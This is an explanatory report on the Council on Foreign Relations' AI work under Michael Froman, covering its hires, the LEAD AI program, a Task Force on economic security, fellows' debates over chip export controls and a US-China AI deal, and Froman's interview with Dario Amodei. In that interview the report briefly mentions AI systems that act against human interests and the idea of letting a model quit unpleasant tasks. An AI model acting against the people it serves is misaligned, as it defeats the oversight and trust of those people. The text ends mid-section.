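# Michael Froman and the Council on Foreign Relations' work on artificial intelligence

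## How CFR is organized and how its AI staff and programs have grown since 2023

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) is a US membership organization, think tank and publisher that focuses on American foreign policy. It was founded in 1921 and has its headquarters in New York and a second office in Washington. Its members include senior officials, executives, scholars and journalists, and it publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Michael Froman, a former US trade representative, became its president in mid-2023. Since then, CFR has hired several researchers to work on artificial intelligence (AI) and started a program on how companies and governments use it.

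### Members, fellows and the no-positions rule

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 Annual Report* (2026), CFR had 5,519 members in June 2026. Members must be US citizens or permanent residents who have applied for citizenship. A current member has to nominate each candidate, and the Board of Directors elects new members twice a year. People aged 28 to 36 can become term members for five years. Members mainly get access to events. CFR holds nearly a thousand a year, at which ministers, generals, chief executives and scholars speak and take questions.

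CFR's research comes from its think tank, the David Rockefeller Studies Program. The program's fellows publish under their own names, and in fiscal year 2026 (July 2025 to June 2026) they produced more than 800 articles, op-eds and reports. CFR also convenes Task Forces, panels of outside experts who deliberate for some months before agreeing on a report with policy recommendations. A CFR fellow usually directs each Task Force. *Foreign Affairs*, which has a circulation of 222,000, belongs to CFR but is editorially independent, as Froman (2025) noted in *President’s Message*.

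CFR "takes no institutional positions on matters of policy", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Annual Report 2023* (2023). Its fellows can disagree about whether to tighten controls on chip exports, and neither they nor its president speak for CFR. In his last message in that report, Richard Haass, Froman's predecessor, wrote that independence applies to the choice of what to study as well as the conclusions, and that it often means turning money down or taking it only with full transparency and complete freedom of action. The choice of subjects matters for AI because a donor can change what a think tank does by funding a topic, without influencing the findings.

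As president, Froman influences CFR mainly by setting its agenda. He announces CFR's large new initiatives, has assembled its senior staff and speaks for the institution in public. Shannon O'Neil, the director of studies, runs the think tank, and the Board appoints the president and elects the members. Under CFR's principles, Froman cannot commit it to a position on AI regulation, and he has no authority to tell a fellow what to conclude or *Foreign Affairs* what to print.

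Froman was deputy national security advisor from 2009 to 2013 and then US trade representative, the president's chief negotiator on trade and investment, until 2017, according to Princeton SPIA's *Council on Foreign Relations Announces Michael Froman Will Serve as New President* (2023), a notice from the university where he earned his first degree. He went on to become vice chairman and president for strategic growth at Mastercard. CFR's Board chose him unanimously to succeed Haass, who had led CFR for twenty years. Trade negotiation combines commercial and security questions, and Froman showed a similar interest in connecting fields in his first message to members. He wrote that some of the most interesting questions lay "at the hinge of various disciplines", and gave technology and intelligence as one example. In the 2023 notice, CFR promised that he would ensure it addressed the effects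 of climate and technology on foreign policy. Froman's own remarks in the notice covered great-power politics, authoritarianism and climate change, but not technology.

### Technology at CFR before mid-2023

CFR was already working on cyber policy before Froman arrived. David Rubenstein, the chairman, counted it among the fields that Haass had added over two decades. Adam Segal directed a Digital and Cyberspace Policy program. An "initiative" of nearly the same name, apparently the program's forerunner, studied how to keep the global internet open, secure and resilient, according to CFR's undated notice *Former Ambassador Kornbluh Joins CFR*. In July 2022 a Task Force with Segal as project director published *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, on foreign policy for a fragmented internet. Tarah Wheeler joined as senior fellow for global cyber policy in the year before Froman took over.

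CFR also did some work on AI. *Lauren Kahn*, an undated author page at The National Interest, describes Kahn as a CFR research fellow who worked on defense innovation with an emphasis on AI. CFR does not list her among its new fellows in any annual report from 2023 onward, so she had probably arrived earlier. In May 2023 CFR put AI governance on the agenda of a conference of think tanks from around the world, and in June it held a session on AI at its own National Conference. CFR's starting point was therefore a cyber program, whose director was on leave in mid-2023, and some peripheral work on AI.

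### Hires and plans, 2023 to 2026

A few months into the job, Froman listed the issues he wanted CFR to address first. He grouped AI with quantum computing and synthetic biology as technologies whose risks and benefits foreign-policy makers had barely begun to absorb. He gave at least as much space to trade, China and climate change, and described the whole list as "initial ideas".

Kat Duffy, the first new fellow of Froman's presidency, started in August 2023, according to The Org's *Kat Duffy*. Her background was in digital rights, and she had overseen more than $100 million in grants for democracy, rights and governance at the State Department and in nonprofits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Welcomes Kat Duffy as a Senior Fellow* describes her job as writing on digital and cyberspace issues, contributing to a blog and maintaining a tracker of cyber operations, with no mention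 of AI. She started so soon after Froman that the search may well have begun under Haass.

A year later, Froman gave technology a larger place in the Council on Foreign Relations' strategy. His message in the *Annual Report 2024* described four "cross-cutting" initiatives, each of which would focus fellows, members, events and digital publishing on one problem. RealEcon, on international economic policy, and the China Strategy Initiative had already begun. A Climate Realism Initiative and a Technology and Policy Initiative would follow in the coming year. The technology initiative was to look for the best ways to foster American innovation and limit the risks of emerging technologies while protecting democracy and national security.

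In 2024, CFR also appointed its first technologist in residence, Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who studies the safety of autonomous systems. Duffy introduced him to members that November, at the meeting recorded in Council on Foreign Relations' *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and thanked the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation for making the post possible. (Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google.) The meeting gives a fair idea of Elbaum's job. He explained how a language model generates text by predicting one word after another, then showed members where it goes wrong. He had asked Microsoft's Copilot how many people work at CFR and got 457. When he asked again from his phone, with typing errors, he got a figure between 1,000 and 5,000.

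Elbaum spent ten months at CFR, partly on research into AI-powered weapons, as he recalls in the University of Virginia's *My sabbatical at CFR*. He remains an adjunct senior fellow, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Elbaum*. The technologist post may have been vacant in 2025–26. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists by type the twelve visiting fellows CFR would host that year, and they include neither a technologist nor a technology diplomat, although CFR had agreed with the State Department to host a technology diplomat from September 2025. CFR has a technologist again for 2026–27, the former Army cyber officer Andre Slonopas, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Andre Slonopas*.

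CFR's largest intake of fellows, nineteen people, came in fiscal year 2025. Two of them work on technology. Michael C. Horowitz joined as senior fellow for technology and innovation. CFR hired Jessica Brandt to work on what AI means for national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *CFR Welcomes Jessica Brandt and Michael Werz as Senior Fellows*, 2025). She had been the first director of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, part of the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. In February 2025, CFR also started *The Interconnect*, a podcast on frontier technologies, with a Stanford University project (Council on Foreign Relations, *CFR and Stanford Emerging Technology Review Launch New Podcast Series*, 2025).

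In fiscal year 2026 CFR took on nine fellows, three of whom work on AI or related technology. Chris McGuire covers China and emerging technology, Vinh Nguyen is senior fellow for AI, and Tony Oweke is research fellow for AI. A fourth new fellow, Jim Baker, is senior fellow for strategic competition but is also one of the experts in CFR's Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program. Segal has returned as director of that program, which now also covers AI governance.

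The Technology and Policy Initiative did not launch on schedule. By 2025 CFR had raised some money for work on national security technologies, but Froman was calling the plan "a forthcoming initiative on technology and national security" and gave no launch date. In its account of fiscal year 2026, CFR describes no initiative under either name. It does describe a Future of American Strategy Initiative, which covers foreign policy in general, and a program called LEAD AI. LEAD AI probably absorbed at least part of the plan, since democracy and national security are central to both, but CFR has not said so. LEAD AI's stated scope is also narrower, since the 2024 plan covered emerging technologies in general.

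### LEAD AI

LEAD AI, the closest thing CFR has to an AI department, began in fiscal year 2026 with Duffy as its director. Its motto is "AI deployment is foreign policy," according to CFR's *Lead AI* page.

The motto rests on the idea that the AI systems organizations build, buy and deploy today will affect the resilience of democracies, national security and the balance of power for decades. Anyone who decides to deploy such a system is therefore making a choice with consequences abroad, whether or not they hold public office. A second slogan, "Deployment decisions are governance decisions", seems to mean that companies and agencies settle much of how AI is governed by how they use it, often before any legislature acts. Much of the foreign-policy debate on AI is about export controls and the firms that train frontier models, the most capable models of their time. LEAD AI focuses instead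 on users, which is why it works with corporate executives and engineers as well as officials and civil society groups.

Duffy's program aims to clarify what trustworthy use of AI looks like in practice and whether it could set American AI apart from what other countries offer. The other aims are to clarify what developing and adopting AI at scale means for national security, what new forms of governance the speed of the technology calls for, and how policy experts and technologists can learn from each other.

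The motto is more an assertion than an argument. A foreign ministry's choice between American and Chinese systems plainly affects foreign policy. It is much harder to show that a retailer's choice to install a customer-service bot does, and CFR offers no test for telling such cases apart. The program is also in slight tension with the no-positions rule, because its goal is to find and spread uses of AI that strengthen democratic principles, and its motto is a thesis that a fellow could dispute. CFR can fairly answer that such a general goal commits it to no particular law or policy. Haass made much the same distinction when he wrote that values, not policy outcomes, defined CFR's purpose.

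LEAD AI mostly organizes events. In spring 2026 it started a monthly series on frontier AI for term members, with sessions on benchmarking (measuring what models can do), threats from AI, national security applications and China's progress. It and CFR's corporate program host salon dinners for executives who oversee AI deployment and adoption at their companies. A "Science Fair" series has extended beyond AI to quantum technology and nuclear fusion. Duffy questioned the director of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for the fusion session.

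Besides Duffy, the program has a coordinator, a research associate and an assistant. The MacArthur Foundation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors and the Hewlett Foundation fund it, but the program's page doesn't give the amounts. None of the three is a technology company, though Hewlett's endowment came from a founder of Hewlett-Packard. LEAD AI's online archive held 24 items, many of them by fellows with other posts at CFR and one by Froman. The Digital and Cyberspace Policy program, which has had many more years to fill its archive, had 1,313.

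### How large a place AI has

The hiring figures for Froman's first three fiscal years look like this:

| Fiscal year | New fellows | Fellows for AI or related technology |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 | 1 (Duffy) |
| 2025 | 19 | 2 (Horowitz, Brandt) |
| 2026 | 9 | 3 (McGuire, Nguyen, Oweke) |

That makes six of 32, a little under a fifth, rising to a third in the latest year. The numbers are so small that one appointment can change these shares considerably. In Haass's last year, CFR took on six fellows from outside, and one of them, Wheeler, worked on cyber policy, so the share of technology posts was already about a sixth. The subject of these posts has changed more clearly than their share, from cyberspace to AI.

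Segal and the six newcomers account for about seven percent of the 103 entries in the Council on Foreign Relations' expert directory in June 2026. Their share of working researchers is slightly higher, because the directory also includes Froman, Haass and some visiting fellows. The group of seven leaves out people such as Sebastian Mallaby, an economics fellow whose 2026 book is about Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The membership has changed less than the staff. People from the technology industry made up 159 of 5,234 members in June 2023 and 196 of 5,397 two years later, still under four percent.

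The Council on Foreign Relations secured more than $80 million in major gifts in fiscal year 2026, the most in its history, but earmarked little of it, if any, for AI. The largest gift, $50 million from the Sue and Edgar Wachenheim Foundation, created a center for peace and security. Hartley Rogers gave $10 million for geoeconomics, outreach to Congress and the Task Forces, and two Kellen family foundations gave $6 million for the term-member program. Another $3.8 million went to nuclear energy, climate and national security, and $2.7 million each to the Future of American Strategy Initiative and to a fellowship in South Korea. These gifts total $75.2 million, and CFR earmarked none of them for AI, so any major gift for AI that year must have come out of the remaining $5 million or so. Some of the larger gifts do support AI work indirectly, since term members attend the LEAD AI series and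 a Task Force published a report on economic security and new technologies in November 2025.

CFR gives Froman little personal credit for this. In CFR's 2024 report, Rubenstein wrote that it had launched important initiatives and added leading scholars under Froman's leadership, which is general praise for his first year. Froman laid out the four-initiative strategy, and in 2025 he described a new emphasis on the West Coast and its technologists as something "we" had done. CFR presents LEAD AI and the AI fellows as the work of the institution or its Studies Program, and Duffy thanked the Schmidts for the technologist's post. The announcement of Froman's appointment also included a promise to take up technology, and Haass had put AI on his own parting list of subjects. Given how fast AI advanced in these years, another president would probably have hired for it as well. The decision to make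 technology one of four priorities in 2024 can be traced to Froman, but it is the only one of the four initiatives that CFR had not launched under its own name by mid-2026.

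## What CFR's studies and Task Forces say about AI

CFR's most formal statement on AI under Froman is a November 2025 Task Force report on how the United States can stay ahead of China in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology. CFR's fellows have since written much more about AI, and they disagree about how much a lead over China is worth and how Washington should seek an agreement with Beijing.

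### The Task Force on economic security

Gina Raimondo, commerce secretary under Joe Biden, chaired the Task Force with Justin Muzinich, a deputy Treasury secretary under Donald Trump, and James Taiclet, chief executive of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, according to the CFR news release *CFR Task Force Outlines Economic Security Plan*. Muzinich and Taiclet also sit on CFR's Board, and Raimondo is a distinguished fellow there, according to CFR's *CFR in 2026* (2026). Jonathan Hillman, senior fellow for geoeconomics, directed the project and wrote the report.

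The Task Force deliberated in private and had 25 members, including former officials, academics and executives from companies such as Dell and JPMorganChase. Under the rule printed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Economic Security* (2025), a member who joins the consensus endorses "the general policy thrust and judgments reached by the group" but need not accept every finding or recommendation. This makes agreement easier to reach, but outsiders cannot tell how many members support a particular proposal.

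The Task Force found that AI had ample funding. American investment was $114 billion in 2024, nearly all of it private, compared with an estimated $98 billion in China, more than half of it public. American institutions produced 40 notable models that year and Chinese institutions produced 15, but Chinese models narrowed the American lead on four major benchmarks by an average of 80 percent. In quantum technology and biotechnology, the Task Force found that private investment was too low because the returns are distant and uncertain.

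The members thought the main near-term danger to AI was in supply chains. China provides at least 60 percent of the chemicals for making chips, about 30 percent of the printed circuit boards and 70 percent of the rare earths that the United States uses. Each is a potential chokepoint, a supply that one country can cut off to put pressure on others. China did this to Japan with rare earths in 2010, and its controls briefly stopped foreign production lines in 2025.

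The Task Force also criticized American export controls, which restrict the supply of goods and technology abroad. In 2021 the bureau responsible for them had 190 enforcement agents and analysts for more than 32 million exports of items with both civilian and military uses. The largest fine it had ever imposed, $300 million, was less than the revenue from the illegal sales. Hillman wrote that such controls "can at best slow an adversary, but only temporarily".

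The recommendations with the clearest prices are these:

| Recommendation | Public money | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Make chip chemicals in the United States | About $3 billion | Up to $17 billion in private capital, 15,600 jobs |
| Build plants for AI server circuit boards | $900 million | $1.6 billion in private investment, up to 8,200 jobs |
| Extend a tax credit to the substrates that connect chips to boards | $750 million | Over $2 billion in foreign investment, up to 14,000 jobs |
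| Buy two quantum computers for the Defense Department | $1.3 billion | $13 billion in private investment |
| Enlarge the national stockpile of critical minerals | $2 billion | About $1.50 of private investment per public dollar |

The projections of private investment are based on what the Council on Foreign Relations report describes as high-level analysis drawing on research by the consulting firm McKinsey. A McKinsey employee was also on the Task Force. The projections are best read as rough orders of magnitude.

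The Task Force also called for a network of biomanufacturing hubs, six-month stockpiles of drug ingredients, and an Economic Security Center at the Commerce Department to coordinate policy, advise other agencies on technology, and exchange information with companies. It wanted fewer export controls, reviewed about every four years, and fines of up to twice the revenue from an illegal sale. None of its AI recommendations concerns model safety.

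No member recorded a dissent. Laura D'Andrea Tyson, an economist at Berkeley, endorsed the report but added a page arguing that deep cuts to federal funding for basic research and attacks on universities' independence were damaging one of the country's main sources of technological strength. The report says little about those cuts and repeatedly presents its proposals as building on the Trump administration's plans, which may have made it easier for a bipartisan group to sign. Froman praised the report in a foreword.

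After publication, the Task Force briefed nearly thirty members of Congress, and some of its recommendations went into draft bills. This is evidence that it has access to lawmakers, but showing influence would require enacted laws or new budgets.

### What experts expect by 2035

In July 2026 Jessica Brandt, Adam Segal and two research associates published *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, a Council on Foreign Relations survey of more than 350 foreign-policy leaders with knowledge of AI, security, governance, civil society or law. Respondents used two sliders, each running from zero to one hundred, to estimate how widely the ability to build frontier models will have spread by 2035 and how coherent the governance of AI will be. The two scales give four possible worlds, with few or many developers under coherent or fragmented rules.

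Respondents largely agreed that governance would be fragmented. More than 80 percent gave it a score below fifty, and the median was 29. They split on capabilities, with 46 percent expecting two or three actors at the frontier and 54 percent expecting dozens of states and other groups. Only one in ten chose a capabilities score between forty and sixty. These figures imply that fewer than a fifth of respondents picked either of the worlds with coherent rules, and that at least a third picked the one with many developers and fragmented rules.

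Brandt and her colleagues also asked what might change these estimates. More than 60 percent of respondents thought that a serious accident, or a government takeover of a leading AI company, would concentrate capabilities. More than 70 percent thought that an accident or a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, and 43 percent thought a treaty would also concentrate capabilities. The researchers suggest that this last group was thinking of nuclear treaties, which limit the number of countries with nuclear weapons.

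The survey's forecast of AI capabilities is weak. Whether the frontier spreads depends largely on the future cost of training models, which is a technical and economic question. Foreign-policy experts have no special insight into it, and the respondents themselves reported low confidence. The scale is also awkward, because a world with eight or ten frontier developers fits neither "two to three actors" nor "dozens". The researchers acknowledge that respondents may have understood diffusion in different ways, since a model that is at the frontier today will be ordinary in 2035. The pessimism about governance deserves more weight, because it is widely shared and concerns a subject closer to the respondents' expertise. But the percentages describe only the people CFR reached, since there is no register of such experts from which to draw a random sample.

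### What a lead over China is worth

Chris McGuire expects computing power to limit frontier AI to a few developers, and he wants them to be American. He worked on the first broad controls on AI chips, which the Biden administration imposed in October 2022. He defended them against Sebastian Mallaby in *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, an episode of Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Spillover*.

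McGuire's case starts from the scaling laws, the observation that models improve as developers put more computing power into them. The machines needed to make advanced chips come mostly from five companies in the United States and allied countries. Washington can therefore restrict any advanced chip made with American technology, even if foreign companies design and produce it. McGuire estimated that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would produce about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions. Nvidia's best chip was about five times better than Huawei's, and under Huawei's own plans the gap would grow to seventeen times in two years. Since each generation of models needs more chips, the controls should hurt more over time.

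Mallaby supported the controls in 2022. He began to doubt them in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model despite them, and a trip to China added to his doubts. One of his objections is that smugglers get chips into China and Chinese companies can legally train their models in American data centers by renting computing power over the internet. McGuire conceded that the rental loophole was now serious and wanted to close it.

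Mallaby's second objection is that people exaggerate the value of a lead in AI. He attributes his change of mind partly to working on his book *The Infinity Machine: Demis Hassabis, DeepMind, and the Quest for Superintelligence*. Many people in the industry expected that a model able to write its own successor would improve so fast that nobody could catch up. In *Foreign Affairs*, Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum, CFR's former technologist in residence, called this expectation the "singularity delusion". A law firm still has to get its clients' consent, protect their data and reorganize its work before even a brilliant model is useful. Mallaby argues that if China is three to six months behind, the country that puts AI to work faster may gain more than the country with the better model.

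McGuire answers that China might make up a gap of a few months by deploying AI faster, but not one of eighteen months or two years. He also said that his case for the controls never depended on an intelligence explosion. His argument about the gap is a good one if the controls can produce so long a lead, but the evidence on that is mixed. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society told CFR's Jim Lindsay that a Chinese food-delivery company had trained a very large model entirely on some 50,000 Huawei chips and had come within a few months of the American frontier. In the same interview, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he argued that the chip restrictions had forced DeepSeek to find cheaper methods. McGuire points out that Chinese companies themselves complain of too little computing power. The controls may have made Chinese developers both slower and more efficient, in which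 case the lead could stay where it is for some time.

Mallaby's third objection is that the United States gave up the chance, in 2022, to treat the spread of AI to terrorists and rogue states as the main threat and ask China to help contain it. He worries most about open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot switch the model off during an attack. He would like Washington and Beijing to restrict powerful open-weight models together and offer other countries access to AI on safe terms, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries civilian nuclear power if they agreed not to build a bomb.

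McGuire shares the worry about open weights but thinks China would never have cooperated in good faith. He believes Chinese leaders see arms control as a trick the Americans used to make the Soviet Union lose the Cold War. Mallaby had met Chinese academics and company heads who took the control of AI seriously, but they do not set their government's policy. Another difficulty for Mallaby's plan is that nearly all Chinese models are open. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) expect Beijing to treat any pressure to restrict them as a disguised attempt to hold back its industry.

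### McGuire's route to an agreement

McGuire does want an agreement with China eventually. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, which came out on September 24, 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, sets out how to get one. McGuire drew on his earlier work on arms control with Russia at the State Department. He argues that countries have signed treaties limiting strategic weapons either when they were roughly equal or when one of them had decided that it could not win. SALT II and the START treaties set identical limits for both sides. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted those terms because he had concluded that his country could not afford to keep competing.

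Neither condition holds for AI. McGuire puts the American lead at six months to a year, and China still believes it can overtake the United States. He therefore recommends talking with China about risks now while widening the lead, until China decides that it cannot catch up and should settle early. To widen the lead, he would deny China chips, the machines that make them, cloud computing and American AI models. He would keep those controls out of the safety talks.

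Peter Salib (2026) raises a fundamental objection to this plan in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, where he argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides. McGuire's best precedent partly supports Salib. The Soviet Union gave up one class of missile in 1987 but kept its intercontinental ones, so it never had to accept inferiority in nuclear weapons as a whole. McGuire is asking China to accept inferiority in a technology that he says both governments regard as a matter of survival.

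McGuire warns that an unsafe model would be catastrophic, yet his sequence puts off any limits until China gives up hope, and nobody can say when that will be. In September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urged both governments to start discussing how to slow development. Craig Martin and Michael Kelly (2026) go further in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, arguing that mutual restraint is already the rational choice for each country. If they are right, the two countries don't need to wait for one side to concede.

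McGuire's critics include some who find him too hard on China and others who find him too willing to negotiate with it. MacCarthy and Schonander think his aims are too ambitious and want specialists from the two governments to exchange methods for testing models and reducing risks, without any bargaining. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject the idea of arms control for AI altogether.

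### Whether Washington can have everything

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026), Mallaby says that policymakers are trying to stay ahead of China, calm an anxious public and keep innovation alive, and that these goals partly conflict. A long safety test before each release, for example, might reassure American voters, but it would also slow American companies and give Chinese ones time to catch up.

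McGuire denies that there has to be a conflict. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he predicts that AI will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites two studies which found that the capabilities of the best models double about every four months. Eight doublings would make them roughly 250 times as capable by election day, though it is hard to know what that would mean in practice. Only 26 percent of voters feel positive about AI, while 46 percent feel negative. If Congress waits for a crisis, he argues, it will probably pass rules that cripple the industry without protecting people.

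He would let the government test models before release, as it tests drugs, and limit how it uses AI to watch citizens. He would also tax some of the gains from AI and support workers who lose their jobs. In his view, a large lead over China gives the United States room to do all this without falling behind.

That works better with a two-year lead than with the one McGuire thinks the country has. If the lead is six months, a three-month delay for testing would use up half of it. Mallaby's argument is therefore stronger for now, although McGuire could fairly say that this is a reason to tighten the controls. Mallaby's emphasis on deployment also makes his trilemma less severe. If what matters is how widely a country uses AI, a short delay at the frontier does little harm, and rules that win the public's trust could speed up adoption.

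### The White House accord

McGuire noted that American companies were holding back their most dangerous models even though no law required them to. The Trump administration's main attempt to get joint commitments from them was the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed on September 29, 2026. The accord recommends safeguards such as independent evaluators and oversight by company boards, and Trump called it "morally binding".

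Connor Martin, a visiting fellow, sharply criticized the accord two days later in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. He had been deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which can make companies accept conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. By law, those conditions must be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce. The accord's wording alone fails that test. The signers only "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits, so no one can prove that a company is in breach. They use "will" only when promising to meet regularly and work out standards.

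Martin also argues that the accord doesn't change companies' financial incentives. Even executives who sincerely want to slow down have to choose where to use limited staff and computing power. Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to the Reuters report he cites. A company in that position will move resources from capability to safety only if safety pays as well, or if failures become expensive enough.

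The best argument for such a document is that it can lead to firmer commitments. Martin himself thinks Trump's signature might signal that the government will not use antitrust law to stop the companies from cooperating on safety, an assurance that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for. MacCarthy and Schonander argue similarly for informal understandings between governments. They point to the 2024 statement in which Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, though neither made a formal commitment. But each government already wanted that restraint for its own reasons and gave up little by agreeing to it. An AI company would give up a great deal by slowing down, so Martin's objection stands. Graylin mentions one way to change companies' incentives, which is to make them liable for the harm their AI causes, as he says China does.

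### Disagreement without a collective position

McGuire and Mallaby give nearly opposite answers on whether the chip controls are working. The Task Force has come closest to a joint answer by keeping to a subject on which Republicans, Democrats and executives already largely agreed. It left out the safety of the models, the subject the fellows have since discussed most.

The range of opinion is narrower than CFR's no-positions rule would allow. McGuire and the Task Force assume that the United States should lead in AI, and Mallaby questions how to measure the lead more than whether to want one. Only Graylin, a guest, rejected the idea of a race altogether. Even with that rule, CFR decides whom to hire and whom to put in front of an audience. For his summer 2026 column *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Froman chose to interview McGuire, a CFR fellow, about how the United States could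 keep its advantage.

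## Events with AI companies and officials, and CFR's ties to the industry

AI executives and officials speak at CFR events, where a presider interviews them and then takes questions from members. According to CFR, some of these conversations are on the record and others are not for attribution, which normally means members may use what they hear but not say who said it. Some of the executives' companies also pay CFR for membership, and a Google executive sits on its Board.

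### Froman's interview with Dario Amodei

In March 2025, Froman presided over a CFR event with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. About 150 people attended in person and 350 online, according to CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Froman covered nine topics in the roughly thirty minutes he had set aside before members' questions.

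Froman began by asking Amodei why he had left OpenAI, and said a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of its mission "all marketing". Amodei replied that he and his future cofounders had recognized the scaling laws in 2019 and 2020 and concluded that the technology would matter for the economy and national security. He said OpenAI's leaders generally agreed but were not serious enough about building it safely. As evidence of Anthropic's commitment, he said the company had studied the inner workings of its models for years with no commercial return, and had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, just before ChatGPT came out. Both examples are specific, and the delay probably did cost Anthropic money. But Amodei declined to go into what OpenAI's leaders had done wrong, and Froman didn't ask.

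Froman pressed harder on Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which ties the precautions the company must take to how dangerous its models are. The policy sorts models into levels patterned on the biosafety levels for handling germs. Amodei placed Anthropic's models at level two, where the risks are comparable to those of other technologies. A level-three model could guide an unskilled person through work on a biological, chemical or radiological weapon that now requires roughly a doctorate in virology. He estimated that this would raise the number of people capable of such destruction from tens of thousands to tens of millions. At that level, Anthropic would have to make the model refuse such requests and protect it from theft. Amodei thought Anthropic's models might reach level three in 2025.

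Froman asked at which level the danger becomes existential and whether a company can come back down from level three. Amodei answered neither question, and Froman did not repeat them. Froman also objected that refusing a narrow set of tasks guards only against misuses somebody has already imagined. Amodei largely conceded this. He said that Anthropic watches how people use each model for early signs of trouble in the next one, and that Anthropic and the government test models before release, but "there's no way to be sure". He said nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people have used it.

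Froman asked whether DeepSeek's success meant that export controls on China do not work. Amodei said that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, while the amount companies are willing to spend rises about tenfold. He argued that because a billion dollars buys a better model than it did a year ago, it matters even more whether a rival can spend that much on chips.

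Froman, a former trade negotiator, then objected to the Biden administration's "diffusion rule," which sorted countries into three groups by their access to American chips. He said countries outside the top group might turn to China, which could end up running AI infrastructure for most of the world. Amodei answered that countries in the middle group could still have very large numbers of chips if the companies hosting them gave security guarantees. He estimated that Nvidia was about four years ahead of Huawei and expected the gap to take ten or twenty years to close, though he granted that the controls might spur on China's chipmakers.

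Froman did not question an inconsistency in Amodei's answers. Amodei first said that DeepSeek had roughly as many chips as its American competitors, but in his next answer he said it had a relatively small amount of computing power, some of it smuggled. The first statement suggests that the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back, and the second suggests that they had. Amodei may have meant that DeepSeek's supply was small compared with the data centers American companies were planning, but Froman did not ask. Amodei called the controls the most important policy for American national security in any field. They also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but Froman did not ask about the company's own interest in them.

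Amodei supported talks with China but doubted that either side would slow down. He saw some chance of a narrow agreement on AI systems that act against human interests, especially if strong evidence of the danger appeared. Just before turning to the members, Froman invited Amodei to describe the plan Anthropic had sent to the White House science office. Amodei asked for strict export controls, government testing of models, help against industrial espionage, faster drug approval, and about fifty gigawatts of additional power for the industry by 2027. He also wanted better measurement of AI's economic effects, and Froman did not challenge any of these proposals.

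### The forecast about code

When Froman asked about jobs, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. Programmers would still have to decide what a program should do and whether its design was secure, and AI would make them more productive for a while. He expected AI to eventually take over those tasks too, and then the same to happen in every industry. Amodei thought it would be more divisive if AI suddenly did a random half of all jobs than if it did all of them, because society would be telling half its people that they were useless. "And instead we're going to say, you're all useless?" Froman asked. Amodei admitted that he had no solution, but pointed out that chess champions are still celebrities almost thirty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov.

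Froman's joke pointed to a real weakness in the answer, but he did not ask about the coding forecast, whose two deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Amodei was therefore right about the direction and, for his own industry, reasonably close on the amount, though "most" falls short of "essentially all". However, he had not limited the forecast to AI companies. Sebastian Mallaby and Sebastian Elbaum's argument that organizations take time to put a good model to use is a reason to expect slower change elsewhere. CFR is a small example. Its web team adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in fiscal year 2026. CFR credits such tools with shortening the time from prototype to launch but does not say how much code they write.

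### What the members asked

Two members asked about Anthropic's business more directly than Froman had. Adem Bunkeddeko asked how Amodei weighed the social and moral effects of AI against the need to build a commercial product. Esther Dyson, a writer on technology, suggested that humans and their business models were a bigger risk than AI itself. Amodei talked to Bunkeddeko about public awareness and the meaning of work, and to Dyson about misuse and energy. He did not address the commercial pressure both had raised. Froman moved on without pressing him, and the members could not follow up because each got only one question.

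Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution asked Amodei whether developers would run out of data. Amodei thought this unlikely, because models had begun to learn from their own reasoning. Froman then asked what else could stop progress. Amodei named a military conflict that cut off the supply of chips, a fall in the stock market that left AI companies short of capital, and the possibility that the new way of learning would prove narrower than it seemed. His answer was useful to the audience, which had just heard him put the chance of Nobel-level AI within about four years at 70 or 80 percent.

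When a member asked about smuggling, Amodei said that five million advanced chips would be worth about $20 billion. That is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of Nvidia's best chips, so a shipment of that size would be worth several times as much, but nobody corrected him. Another member asked about Anthropic's research into the welfare of its models, and Amodei said the company was considering a button that would let a model quit an unpleasant task. Froman returned to this at the end, asking what it would mean to be human in such a world.

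### Other AI events and who presided

Froman has presided over only some of CFR's main events on AI and technology:

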